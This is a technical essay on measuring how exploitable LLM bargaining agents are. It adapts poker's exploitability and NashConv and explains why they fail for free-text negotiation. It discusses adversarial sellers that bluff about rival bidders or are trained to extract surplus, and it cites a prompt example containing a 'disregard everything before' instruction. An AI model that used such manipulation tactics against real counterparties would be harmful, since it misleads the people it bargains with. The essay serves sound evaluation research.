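# Measuring exploitability in open-ended natural-language bargaining

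## Bargaining agents and what exploitability means in poker

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates a deal on someone's behalf. It exchanges messages and price offers with another party and decides when to accept. Many recent agents run on large language models and bargain in ordinary sentences, so a seller can plead, invent a deadline or bluff about a rival bidder. The agent may then pay more than it had to. Its developer would like to know how much it could lose in this way to the most skilful possible opponent. Researchers in computer poker have a measure of this kind, called exploitability, and can compute it exactly for some games.

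### A bargain over 40

Suppose a buyer's agent may pay at most 100 for an item that costs the seller 60 to supply. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each side would accept. Each side knows only its own. They have ten rounds, and in every round each side can write whatever it likes and attach a price offer, which the other may accept. A deal at price p gives the buyer 100 − p and the seller p − 60. At any price, these payoffs add up to 40, which is the surplus, the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. At a price of 75, the buyer gets 25 and the seller 15. If neither side has accepted an offer by the end of the tenth round, each gets its disagreement payoff of zero.

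Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built nearly this game for language models. Their simulator separates binding offers from the free text, because a price mentioned in conversation might be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and nobody can score the bargain without knowing which. They report that even leading models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than walking away. They give any deal past an agent's limit a payoff of minus infinity, which is harsher than the scoring in the example, where a buyer who pays 105 loses 5.

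The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines its next message and offer from everything it has seen so far (its own limit, the messages and the offers). A policy can do well against one counterparty and terribly against another. For example, a buyer policy might haggle sensibly for nine rounds but accept any price below 100 in the tenth, because a small gain beats none. A seller in a hurry settles at 75 in round four, but one who has worked out the rule stalls, asks for 99 in the last round and takes 39 of the 40. Testing the policy only against hurried sellers would not reveal this weakness, however many bargains were run.

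### Zero-sum games, best responses and the value

Two-player poker is simpler than bargaining in that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In the example above, a breakdown leaves both sides worse off, which is the first difficulty in applying the measure to bargaining. When player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂, u₁(π₁, π₂) is player 1's average payoff and u₂(π₁, π₂) is player 2's. The game is zero-sum if u₁ + u₂ = 0 for every pair of policies.

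A best response to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Call player 2's best response to π₁ b₂(π₁), and player 1's best response to π₂ b₁(π₂). A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives player 1 the same average payoff, v₁, the value of the game for that player. It is also the most that player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who knows the policy and picks the worst reply to it:

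v₁ = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

and v₂ = −v₁. The exploitability of player 1's policy is the shortfall from that guarantee:

exploitability(π₁) = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂(π₁)).

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always plays rock earns −1 against paper, so their exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. This is the highest exploitability possible in the game, and Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that any policy that never randomises has it. A player who plays each shape a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent, so their exploitability is 0. A player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half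 the games and loses a quarter.

A player who throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one-third each ties, on average, with a player who always throws rock. The equilibrium policy keeps the first player from losing on average, but it doesn't exploit the opponent's mistake. A thousand games between them would therefore make them look equally good, even though the second player would lose every game to an opponent who always throws paper.

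### Why nobody needs to know the value

The formula has v₁ in it, and for a large game computing the value is about as hard as finding an equilibrium. NashConv gets round this. It is the sum, over both players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [u₁(b₁(π₂), π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)] + [u₂(π₁, b₂(π₁)) − u₂(π₁, π₂)].

The two subtracted terms add up to zero, because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

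NashConv(π₁, π₂) = u₁(b₁(π₂), π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂(π₁)).

That is just the winnings of two best responders, one attacking each policy. Adding the two players' exploitabilities gives the same thing:

[v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂(π₁))] + [v₂ − u₂(b₁(π₂), π₂)].

Here v₁ and v₂ cancel, and flipping the sign of one player's payoff turns it into the other's. (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give this derivation too, though their printed version drops a minus sign in the last step.)

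The two sums are equal, but their parts differ, so it is easy to attribute the weakness to the wrong player. In a zero-sum game, the amount one player could gain by switching strategies measures how exploitable the other player is. For example, if player 1 always throws rock and player 2 randomises evenly, only player 2 could gain by switching, since paper would win 1, and that gain reflects player 1's weakness.

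A poker program plays both seats in turn, so it has a policy for each. Researchers report its exploitability as the average over the two seats, which is half of NashConv. Some papers report NashConv and others exploitability, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) notes, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two solely because they use different measures.

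### Walking the tree

The remaining step is to find the best responses. A game tree starts at the deal and branches at every card and every bet, and its leaves are finished hands with their payoffs. A player cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Game theorists call such a group of positions an information set, or a decision point. A policy assigns a probability to each action at each information set.

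Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) describe the standard calculation in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. It holds the opponent's policy fixed and works down the game tree from the best responder's side, tracking a "reach probability" for each hand the opponent might have. This is the probability that chance dealt the hand and that the policy then took the actions seen so far. Scaled to add up to one, the reach probabilities are the best responder's beliefs about the hidden cards. At each leaf, the calculation multiplies the payoff against each possible hand by that hand's reach probability and adds the results. It then works back up the tree, adding the branches together where chance or the opponent moved and keeping the branch with the highest total where the best responder moved. The total at the root is what the best response earns.

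Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, is small enough to work through one step of the best-response calculation by hand. Each player puts in 1 and is dealt a jack, queen or king, and a player may bet 1 more. Suppose the best responder holds the queen and faces a bet from an opponent who bets every king and half of their jacks. The opponent was equally likely to be dealt the king or the jack, so the reach probabilities are 1/2 for the king and 1/4 for the jack. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 to the king, for a total of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/2. Folding loses 1 against either card, for a total of −3/4, so calling is better. If the opponent never bet the jack, calling would total −1 and folding −1/2, and the best response would be to fold.

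The calculation requires the opponent's whole policy, including how often the opponent would have bet with a jack in a hand where they actually held the king.

People have done this for a real game, heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has two players ("heads-up") and bet sizes fixed by the rules ("limit"). Each player has two private cards, five shared cards come out in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. The game has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting every position would take ten years even at three billion positions a second (they counted 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions; later papers give 3.16 × 10¹⁷).

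Their main shortcut relies on the opponent not being able to see the best responder's cards. The opponent's reach probabilities are therefore the same for every hand the best responder could hold, so one pass over the *public* events (the bets and the shared cards) can evaluate all of those hands, up to 1,326, together. Merging deals that differ only by a swap of suits made the tree a further 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces and took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

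### What the number showed that win rates had not

Programs had played one another for years in the Annual Computer Poker Competition before anyone knew how much they could lose to a worst-case opponent. Johanson and colleagues computed this for seven entrants from 2010 and found that they were exploitable for between 135 and 422 milliblinds per game. A milliblind is a thousandth of the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per game, and a strong professional hopes to win about 50.

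The tournament results had given little sign of that spread. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, was exploitable for 300 milliblinds. One version of a program called Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by 3 ± 2 milliblinds but was exploitable for only 135. PULPO, which won the event that rewarded total winnings against the field, was exploitable for 399. Its designers had not been aiming for low exploitability, and maximizing winnings against a tournament's entrants is a different task from limiting losses to the opponent best able to exploit the program.

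Four years later the same research group had reduced exploitability almost to zero. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, the extended version of a January 2015 *Science* article, describe a program called Cepheus with an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per game. Computing its policy took 68.5 days and 900 processor-core years. To decide whether 0.986 was close enough to zero, they imagined a perfect exploiter playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, luck would make the result uncertain by about 1 milliblind per game, so the exploiter could not show with 95% confidence that Cepheus falls short of an exact solution.

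The same calculation bounds the value of the game, which nobody had known. Cepheus earns at least 87.7 milliblinds as dealer against any opponent, and an opponent who deals against Cepheus earns at most 89.7, so the game's value to the dealer lies between these two figures. Up to rounding, the width of that interval is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability.

Bowling and colleagues played the older programs against Cepheus. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did modestly better than the 2008 version, losing 18.9 milliblinds per game instead of 22.5. Against a best response, however, the 2009 version loses 440.8 and the 2008 version 266.8. The newer program was built with a method that guarantees nothing about the worst case, and the games against Cepheus did not reveal this weakness because a near-perfect opponent does not target the other player's mistakes.

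Exploitability is valued because it limits how much a program can lose on average to any opponent, including ones nobody has built yet. If a program's exploitability is 1 milliblind, no opponent can win more than that from it on average over the two seats. A win rate describes only one pairing and doesn't reliably rank programs, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

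The guarantee describes play against an opponent who knows the entire policy, though, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary without that knowledge could win the full 135 milliblinds from their least exploitable program. Exploitability also doesn't distinguish hard-to-find weaknesses from obvious ones. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

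### Where the exact calculation stops

Letting players choose the size of their bets makes all of this infeasible. In the no-limit game that the competition adopted in 2010, a player can bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to a stack of 20,000. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ after merging equivalent suits, and called the outlook "bleak". The cards are the same as in the limit game, so nearly all of the growth comes from the extra actions available on each turn.

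Exploitability can be computed exactly for medium-sized games. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does so in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, the largest with 27 million information sets. The five include a form of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which the players cannot see each other's moves. For no-limit hold'em, researchers have had to simplify the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reports exploitability only for a reduced endgame, in which both players skip the betting in the first two rounds, the first four shared cards are always the same, and a player has at most nine possible actions. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an opponent to exploit a fixed policy. Such an opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win, not an exact figure. For no-limit hold'em,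 they also limited players to four choices a turn: fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything.

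## Why the poker measure does not carry over to bargaining in language

The poker measure of exploitability already fails for a bargain without text, in which each side names a single price, so the number of possible moves is not the main problem. It is still a problem, because exploitability can't be calculated exactly even in no-limit hold'em, where players have too many bets to choose from, and an agent that writes free text has far more moves than any poker player.

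### How many messages there are

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, different messages of 100 tokens, while no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points in total. If both sides write one such message in each of ten rounds, they can have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different conversations, not counting the prices they could offer. Most of these would be gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages.

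Nobody will ever search that whole tree, but the most any seller could earn on average against a given buyer is still a definite number if payoffs are bounded. In the bargain over 40, the buyer can pay 100 and the seller's cost is 60. Suppose the software only accepts prices from 0 to 200. The seller's payoff then stays between −60 and 140, whatever anyone writes. Since every seller policy's average payoff lies within those bounds, these averages have a supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If messages also have a maximum length and prices are in whole cents, the game is finite, and some seller policy earns exactly that amount.

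Even the finiteness is dispensable. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, study games whose actions are continuous quantities such as money or time, and they define what a player could gain by switching as a supremum over all the alternatives. Suppose a buyer accepts any price strictly below 100 in the last round, and prices can be any real number. A seller can earn 39, 39.9 or 39.99, but never 40, so no best response exists. The supremum is still 40, and some policy comes as close to it as anyone likes. (Martin and Sandholm go on to train neural networks to approximate best responses in such games.)

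Poker researchers shrank the game tree by merging deals that differ only by a swap of suits, and economists simplify talk in a similar way. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that a person who can "say something" can choose any reasonably short English utterance, but they then analyse the game as if she had only two choices. This is fair if the listener reacts only to what a message means. But a language model may react differently to two sentences with the same meaning. If so, the tester can't merge them without first knowing how the agent responds to each, which is what the test is meant to find out.

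### Both sides can lose

In poker, NashConv made it possible to measure exploitability without knowing the value of the game, because the two players' payoffs added up to zero and dropped out of the sum. In the bargain over 40 the payoffs add up to 40 if there is a deal and to 0 if there isn't. Write π_B and π_S for the buyer's and seller's policies, and b_B and b_S for their best responses. What is left is

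NashConv(π_B, π_S) = u_B(b_B(π_S), π_S) + u_S(π_B, b_S(π_B)) − 40 × (probability that π_B and π_S reach a deal).

The last term depends on both policies. The sum is still well defined, and it is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm call this sum exploitability in every game, zero-sum or not. But a developer wants to know about a single policy, and the sum describes a pair.

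Suppose a buyer offers 80 in every round and would accept any price up to 80. Three sellers never name a price, but each accepts any offer that reaches a certain minimum.

| Seller's minimum | Outcome | Buyer could gain by switching | Seller could gain by switching | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | deal at 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | deal at 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | no deal | 10 | 20 | 30 |

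The buyer's policy is the same in every row, but the score ranges from 0 to 30. The 10 in the middle row reflects a soft seller whom the buyer failed to press for a lower price. In the last row, the seller could earn 20 by lowering the price to 80, and the buyer would also earn 20. That could not happen in poker, where one player loses whatever the other gains by playing better.

The part of the sum that depends on the buyer alone is the most that any seller could earn against it, which is 20 in every row. This part doesn't measure exploitability on its own, because a seller's earnings aren't a buyer's losses, and a buyer that never buys anything would get the best possible score.

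### The worst opponent refuses to trade

The original definition of exploitability compares what a single policy earns against its worst opponent with the most that any policy could guarantee. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who wants to minimize the player's payoff behaves the same way as one who wants to maximize their own. The two behave differently in bargaining, where the definition uses the opponent who does the player the most harm.

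For a buyer, one such opponent is a seller who rejects every offer and makes none. Every buyer policy earns 0 against this seller, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. A buyer who never pays more than its limit never earns less than 0 either. The best guarantee is therefore the disagreement payoff,

max over π_B of min over π_S of u_B(π_B, π_S) = 0,

and every buyer who never accepts a loss achieves it. For all of them,

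exploitability(π_B) = 0 − min over π_S of u_B(π_B, π_S) = 0 − 0 = 0.

If a buyer opens every conversation by announcing that its limit is 100 and that it will gladly pay that much, any sensible seller charges 100 and the buyer gives away the entire surplus. Yet its exploitability is 0, the same as that of a buyer that no seller can ever push above 65.

The measure does detect one kind of failure, which is accepting a deal at a loss. If a seller can talk a buyer into paying 105, that buyer's exploitability is at least 5. This matters because leading models sometimes accept such deals. Under the harsher scoring that Bergemann and colleagues use, exploitability could only be zero or infinite.

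Forced bets prevent this problem in poker. A player can refuse to play only by folding, which gives the opponent the forced bet. In bargaining, a seller who harms the buyer by refusing to deal can lose up to 40, but a worst case taken over all sellers ignores the seller's loss.

Considering only sellers who maximize their own earnings rules out spite, but the measure then rewards stubborn buyers. A buyer who would accept any price up to 100 earns nothing, which seems right. But a buyer who never goes above 61 earns 39, because a seller who knows this policy can do no better than sell at 61. An opponent's knowledge of a player's policy can therefore help the player in bargaining, though never in poker. The score also depends on which costs the tester thinks sellers have, since the same buyer would lose a deal worth 30 if the seller's cost were 70. Poker requires no such assumption because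 the deck determines the probability of each hand. Any replacement definition has to include assumptions about sellers and state them.

### Too many equilibria to compare with

One could instead measure how far an agent's earnings fall short of what it would earn in equilibrium. In poker this is the same thing, because every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff. Bargaining has no such common payoff, and the simplest bargaining game, the Nash demand game, shows why. In the version in *Bargaining Overheads* (Rasmusen 1999), two players simultaneously name a share of a pie. If the shares fit within the pie, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

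Suppose the pie is the surplus of 40 and both limits are public. The buyer demands 25 and the seller 15, which means a price of 75. If either alone asked for more, the demands would exceed 40 and both would get nothing, while asking for less would only reduce their own share. These demands are therefore an equilibrium, and the same argument works for any two demands that add up to 40, so every price from 60 to 100 is an equilibrium price. Both sides demanding the full 40 is also an equilibrium, though it produces no deal, because neither can gain by lowering their demand alone.

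A buyer who pays 75 has therefore done 15 worse than in the equilibrium at 60, 25 better than in the one at 100, and the same as in the one at 75. An agent also cannot safely learn an equilibrium policy and rely on it, as a poker program can. If a buyer plays the equilibrium at 70 and the seller plays the one at 90, they reach no deal, although each is playing an equilibrium policy.

Private limits do not narrow the set of equilibria. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a game in which each side submits one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The handbook chapter *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives an equilibrium of this game for limits uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A seller with limit s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer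 with limit b offers 2b/3 + 1/12.

When limits range from 0 to 120, these rules have the seller ask for 2s/3 + 30 and the buyer offer 2b/3 + 10. A buyer with a limit of 100 offers 76.67, a seller with a cost of 60 asks for 70, and they trade at 73.33. The buyer has understated their limit and the seller has overstated their cost. They trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's cost by at least 30, a quarter of the range. If the seller's cost were 75, they would not trade, although there would be 25 to share. Across all pairs of limits, the traders capture 84% of the gains they could have made.

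Other equilibria are easy to construct. In one, every seller with a cost up to 80 asks for exactly 80, every buyer with a limit of 80 or more offers exactly 80, and everyone else makes an offer that can't lead to a deal. The buyer with a limit of 100 can't improve on this, since a lower offer loses the deal and a higher one raises the price. Any other fixed price also gives an equilibrium. So does having all sellers ask for 120 and all buyers offer 0, in which case no one trades. For the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60, the price can again be anything between their limits. These equilibria also allow different amounts of trade. A fixed price of 60 captures 75% of the possible gains, while a fixed price of 80 captures only 67%.

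Adding more rounds does not generally leave a single equilibrium. *Bargaining with Mechanisms*, a preliminary draft from 2024, cites earlier work showing that games typically have several equilibria when one side has private information and both sides can make offers. Theorists can sometimes narrow these to one by adding assumptions about how players interpret unexpected moves, but a tester who did so would be measuring an agent against those assumptions.

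### Some lost deals are nobody's mistake

A tester could compare the agent's share with the full surplus instead of with an equilibrium. If the surplus was 40 and the buyer got 25, the remaining 15 would count as a loss. Failing to reach a deal when one would have suited both sides would also count as a loss.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that self-interested bargainers can't avoid all such losses. Suppose the two limits are private and independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap so that a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Suppose also that either side may walk away and no outsider adds money. Then no bargaining procedure, whether sealed offers or free conversation, has an equilibrium in which every worthwhile deal goes through.

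Ausubel and colleagues prove it by working out how much money it would take to remove the incentive to lie. A mediator could ask both sides for their limits and, if they trade, charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's limit. Neither side then has any reason to lie, because their own report affects only whether the trade happens, not what they pay or receive. But in the bargain over 40, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100, so the mediator loses 40 by giving each side the whole surplus. The mediator could try to recover the money with an entry fee, but a buyer with the lowest possible limit expects to gain little or nothing and would rather stay away than pay much. The fees that everyone would accept always fall short of the deficit.

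With limits spread evenly over the same range, any equilibrium can deliver at most 84% of the gains, and the sealed-offer rules above achieve this. So a buyer that misses some good deals may be bargaining as well as anyone could. If everyone knows a deal is worthwhile, the theorem doesn't apply, because a fixed price between the two ranges works every time. Correlated limits can also make efficient trade possible.

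The 84% depends on both sides leaving when their sealed offers fail to produce a deal, a condition that is hard to maintain in conversation. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 cases out of 32, the failed offers reveal that a deal was possible after all, so people who can keep talking have every reason to do so. The chapter adds that even a round of talk before the offers may upset the equilibrium.

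### What talk can change

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin explain that there is always a "babbling equilibrium", in which talk is meaningless. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well babble, and if the speaker babbles, the listener is right to ignore it. If this were the only equilibrium, a tester could delete the text and study the offers alone.

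Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can convey information in equilibrium even when the speaker has some reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin illustrate their model with a worker, Sally, who would like her employer to think her slightly abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't handle. Suppose her ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants the employer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The employer takes "low" to mean an ability below 0.3, which averages 0.15, and "high" to mean anything above that, which averages 0.65. If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so either word suits her equally well. If her ability is below 0.3, she truthfully says "low", because "high" would raise the estimate too far. If it is above 0.3, she prefers to say "high". If she wanted the estimate to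 be 0.25 too high, the cutoff would drop to 0 and the two words could no longer tell the employer anything about her ability.

A buyer haggling over price seems to be in a worse position than Sally, since it always wants the seller to believe that its limit is low. But it also wants a deal, and may lose one by sounding too reluctant. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) is the standard reference for the claim in its title. Sellers face the same tension in online bargaining. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will cut the price for a quick sale. Sellers who would rather wait for a good price have no reason to copy them.

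How much talk can achieve depends on what the two sides are trading and who sets the price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, let a buyer and a seller exchange messages for any fixed number of rounds, after which the seller posts a final price. With a single good, they prove, every equilibrium gives both sides the same expected payoffs as one in which the messages convey nothing. (This doesn't contradict Farrell and Gibbons. In the sealed-offer game, which talk can upset, both sides name a price.)

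In their example, a buyer values an item at 100, 50 or 10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%. The seller's cost is 40 with probability 40% and otherwise 0. Without talk, the seller charges 50 whatever her cost. The buyer then proposes a code in which "B" means he values the item at 50 and "A" means he values it at 100 or 10. After "B" the seller would charge 50, and after "A" she would charge 100 if her cost is 40 and 10 if it is 0. If the buyer sticks to the code, the seller's average profit rises from 11.90 to 15.60 and the buyer's average gain from 2.50 to 2.70. But a buyer who values the item at 50 gains nothing by saying "B", while saying "A" gives him a 60% chance of paying only 10, for an average gain of 24. The seller knows he will therefore say "A", so the code is useless.

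With small complications, talk can affect the outcome again. In another of their examples, a dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost her 30, and the buyer doesn't yet know the colour. Half the buyers are "sticklers", who would pay 40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who would pay 48 for their favourite and 46 for the other. If nobody speaks, the dealer charges 46, and on average she earns 8 and the buyer gains 0.5. If the buyer first names a favourite colour, the dealer charges 40 when the car matches and 46 when it doesn't. Her average profit rises to 9 and the buyer's average gain to 2. An enthusiast gains nothing by lying, because a lie only moves the discount to the colour they like less.

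Talk can also hurt the buyer. In a third example, a seller with two goods asks the buyer which one he values more before she posts her prices. This raises her expected profit from 335 to 339 and lowers the buyer's gain from 15 to 11. The buyer can't avoid this by keeping quiet, since the seller can announce that she will take silence as a preference for the first good.

As a simple defence, a developer could build an agent that ignores everything except binding offers and reveals nothing in its own messages. No seller could then trick it with an invented rival bidder. With one good and a posted price, the agent would lose nothing it could have earned in equilibrium. It would earn less in some other bargains, such as the car dealer example, where it would earn 0.5 and a talkative buyer would earn 2.

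All of this assumes that players give talk exactly the weight it deserves, but an agent under test may not. If a buyer raises its offer by 5 whenever a seller mentions another interested party, every seller who notices will mention one, and no theorem about equilibrium limits the buyer's losses. People aren't ideal listeners or liars either. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman, in which people who could talk while bargaining captured more of the gains than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows. They take this to suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Two honest bargainers do well together, but a buyer who honestly tells a dishonest seller its limit will probably pay close to it.

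A fixed agent still has a worst-case or best-responding counterparty when the players can talk, but finding one means searching through many more moves. Talk causes a bigger problem for anyone who wants an equilibrium as a benchmark, because it also adds equilibria, and which ones exist can depend on the number of available messages. Amitai (1996), in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, proved that for every number n, some equilibrium payoffs are possible only if the players have at least n messages to choose from. A cap on message length makes the game finite, but it may also change which outcomes are equilibria.

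### Working out the limit from the words

The exact calculation in poker tracks how likely the opponent was to reach the current position with each possible hand. To find the best response to a buyer's agent, a seller needs the same probability for each limit the buyer might have. If the limit is a whole number from 61 to 100, there are only 40 possibilities to track, against up to 1,326 poker hands, which by itself would make the calculation easier.

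Messages make exploitability hard to measure because the best response can depend on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 is about to name a final price and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 80 or 100. Asking for 80 earns 20 for certain. Asking for 100 earns 40 half the time, which is also 20 on average. Then the buyer writes, "I really can't go above 75." Say the buyer sends this exact message with a probability of three in a million when its limit is 80 and one in a million when it is 100. By Bayes' rule, the seller should now think 80 is three times as likely as 100. Asking for 100 would earn only 10 on average, so the seller should ask for 80. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same message would make 100 three times as likely as 80, and the seller should ask for 100, which would earn 30 on average.

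A developer may be able to compute the probability of a message under each possible limit. A language model gives a probability for each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of any text (Hongler and Emil, 2025, *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*). Someone with access to the model can therefore rerun the conversation under each limit and compute how likely the message was. Someone who can only chat with the agent would have to estimate the probabilities from samples, and a message with a one-in-a-million chance will hardly ever turn up twice. Agents that reason privately before they write are harder still, because the probability of a message is then a sum over all the private reasoning that could have led to it. Even the learned exploiters of Timbers and colleagues need these probabilities. Their search draws hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by the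 opponent's policy, and they acknowledge that it works only when the full set of beliefs is small enough to write out.

A seller who knows the probabilities still has to find the most profitable message. Hongler and Emil note a similar difficulty in a simpler problem, where a model can easily score any proposed continuation of a text, but there is probably no efficient general way to find the most likely one. The seller has to search the same enormous space, and can score a message only by working out how the rest of the bargain would go.

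Sensitivity to wording adds to the difficulty. Hongler and Emil describe a prompt that repeats "Elephant" five times and then asks for five random animals, with an instruction to disregard everything before the question. They say the model's answers will differ statistically from those it gives when other words come first. This is an illustration with no reported measurements, and it does not involve prices. But if a buyer's agent is at all sensitive in this way, its reply to one phrasing of an offer is only a rough guide to its reply to another. The seller would have to work out the probabilities again for every paraphrase.

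Before any messages arrive, the seller needs some idea of which limits buyers are likely to have. The deck determines the probability of every poker hand, but bargaining has no equivalent, so the tester has to choose how often buyers have a limit of 80 or 100. This is a choice about what to measure, but it is easy to state openly.

### What unlimited computing would leave unsolved

A fast enough computer could find a best response to any fixed bargaining agent, given the agent's full policy and a stated distribution of limits. It would go through every possible conversation and work out every belief exactly. The number of messages and the calculation of beliefs are therefore computational obstacles, larger versions of the one that prevents exact calculation in no-limit poker. Testers can use the same remedy as in poker, which is to search for a good response instead of a perfect one.

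Using the poker formula, the same computer would still calculate an exploitability of zero for the buyer who hands over the whole surplus. To calculate NashConv, it would need to be told which seller to pair with the buyer, and to calculate a shortfall from equilibrium, it would need to be told which equilibrium to use. These obstacles are conceptual, because someone has to decide which counterparties count and what the agent should have earned against them before there is anything to compute.

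## Definitions of exploitability that can be stated for bargaining

The four definitions below give exploitabilities of 0, 12.6, 16.6 and 0.6 for the same buyer. This is the buyer from the bargain over 40, where the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's cost is 60. Suppose ordinary sellers close every deal with it at 78. An exploiter, meaning a seller trained to earn as much as it can from this buyer, raises the price to 94 but loses one deal in ten because the buyer walks away. The averages in the table include the failed bargains.

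| | Deals closed | Price | Seller earns | Buyer keeps | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sellers | 100% | 78 | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Exploiter | 90% | 94 | 30.6 | 5.4 | 36 |
| Change | | | +12.6 | −16.6 | −4 |

### (a) Loss below the disagreement payoff

The narrowest definition counts only deals that leave the agent worse off than no deal at all. For a buyer's policy π_B and a seller's policy π_S,

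shortfall(π_B, π_S) = (share of bargains that end in a losing deal) × (average loss in those deals).

The buyer in the table never pays more than 100, so its shortfall is 0. A buyer that paid 105 in 2% of its bargains would have a shortfall of 0.1, however much it earned in the other 98%.

Bergemann and colleagues measured how often language models accept such deals. In a third of their bargains, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's limit, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. As the seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its cost in 23 of 1,000 such bargains (2.3%). The figures for each pairing imply that all 23 deals were with one of its five buyers, OpenAI's o3, which got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of their bargains. Without o3 among the buyers, the measured shortfall would have been zero.

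Newer models rarely fail in this way, at least against undemanding counterparties. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents against simulated counterparties that set their prices by formula and never break their own limits. Each agent faced 600 bargains in which no price was acceptable to both sides. Twelve agents closed no deals and the other closed one, but one of the twelve, GLM-5.1, sometimes made offers beyond its own limit and avoided a loss only because no deal followed.

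A developer can bring the shortfall to zero with a few lines of code outside the model that compare every price with the limit and block any losing offer or acceptance. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) protect the seller in their simulator by intercepting any reply that breaks its cost limit. Such a check is worth having, and a tester should leave it on if the deployed agent will have it. But a buyer with a limit of 100 that would otherwise pay 105 can still pay 100, which gives away the whole surplus. The check also covers only the price. Offers in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator have a field for extras such as a bonus or a bundle, and a buyer could promise extras worth more than it saved on the price.

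### (b) The counterparty's gain

A shortfall of zero is no comfort to the owner of a buyer that pays 94 when it could have paid 78. The second definition measures how much a profit-seeking seller can get out of the agent, over and above some benchmark:

gain(π_B) = max over π_S in C of u_S(π_B, π_S) − G₀.

C is a declared class of sellers, and G₀ is the benchmark, an amount a seller could be expected to earn anyway. If G₀ is the 18 that ordinary sellers earn, the gain is 30.6 − 18 = 12.6.

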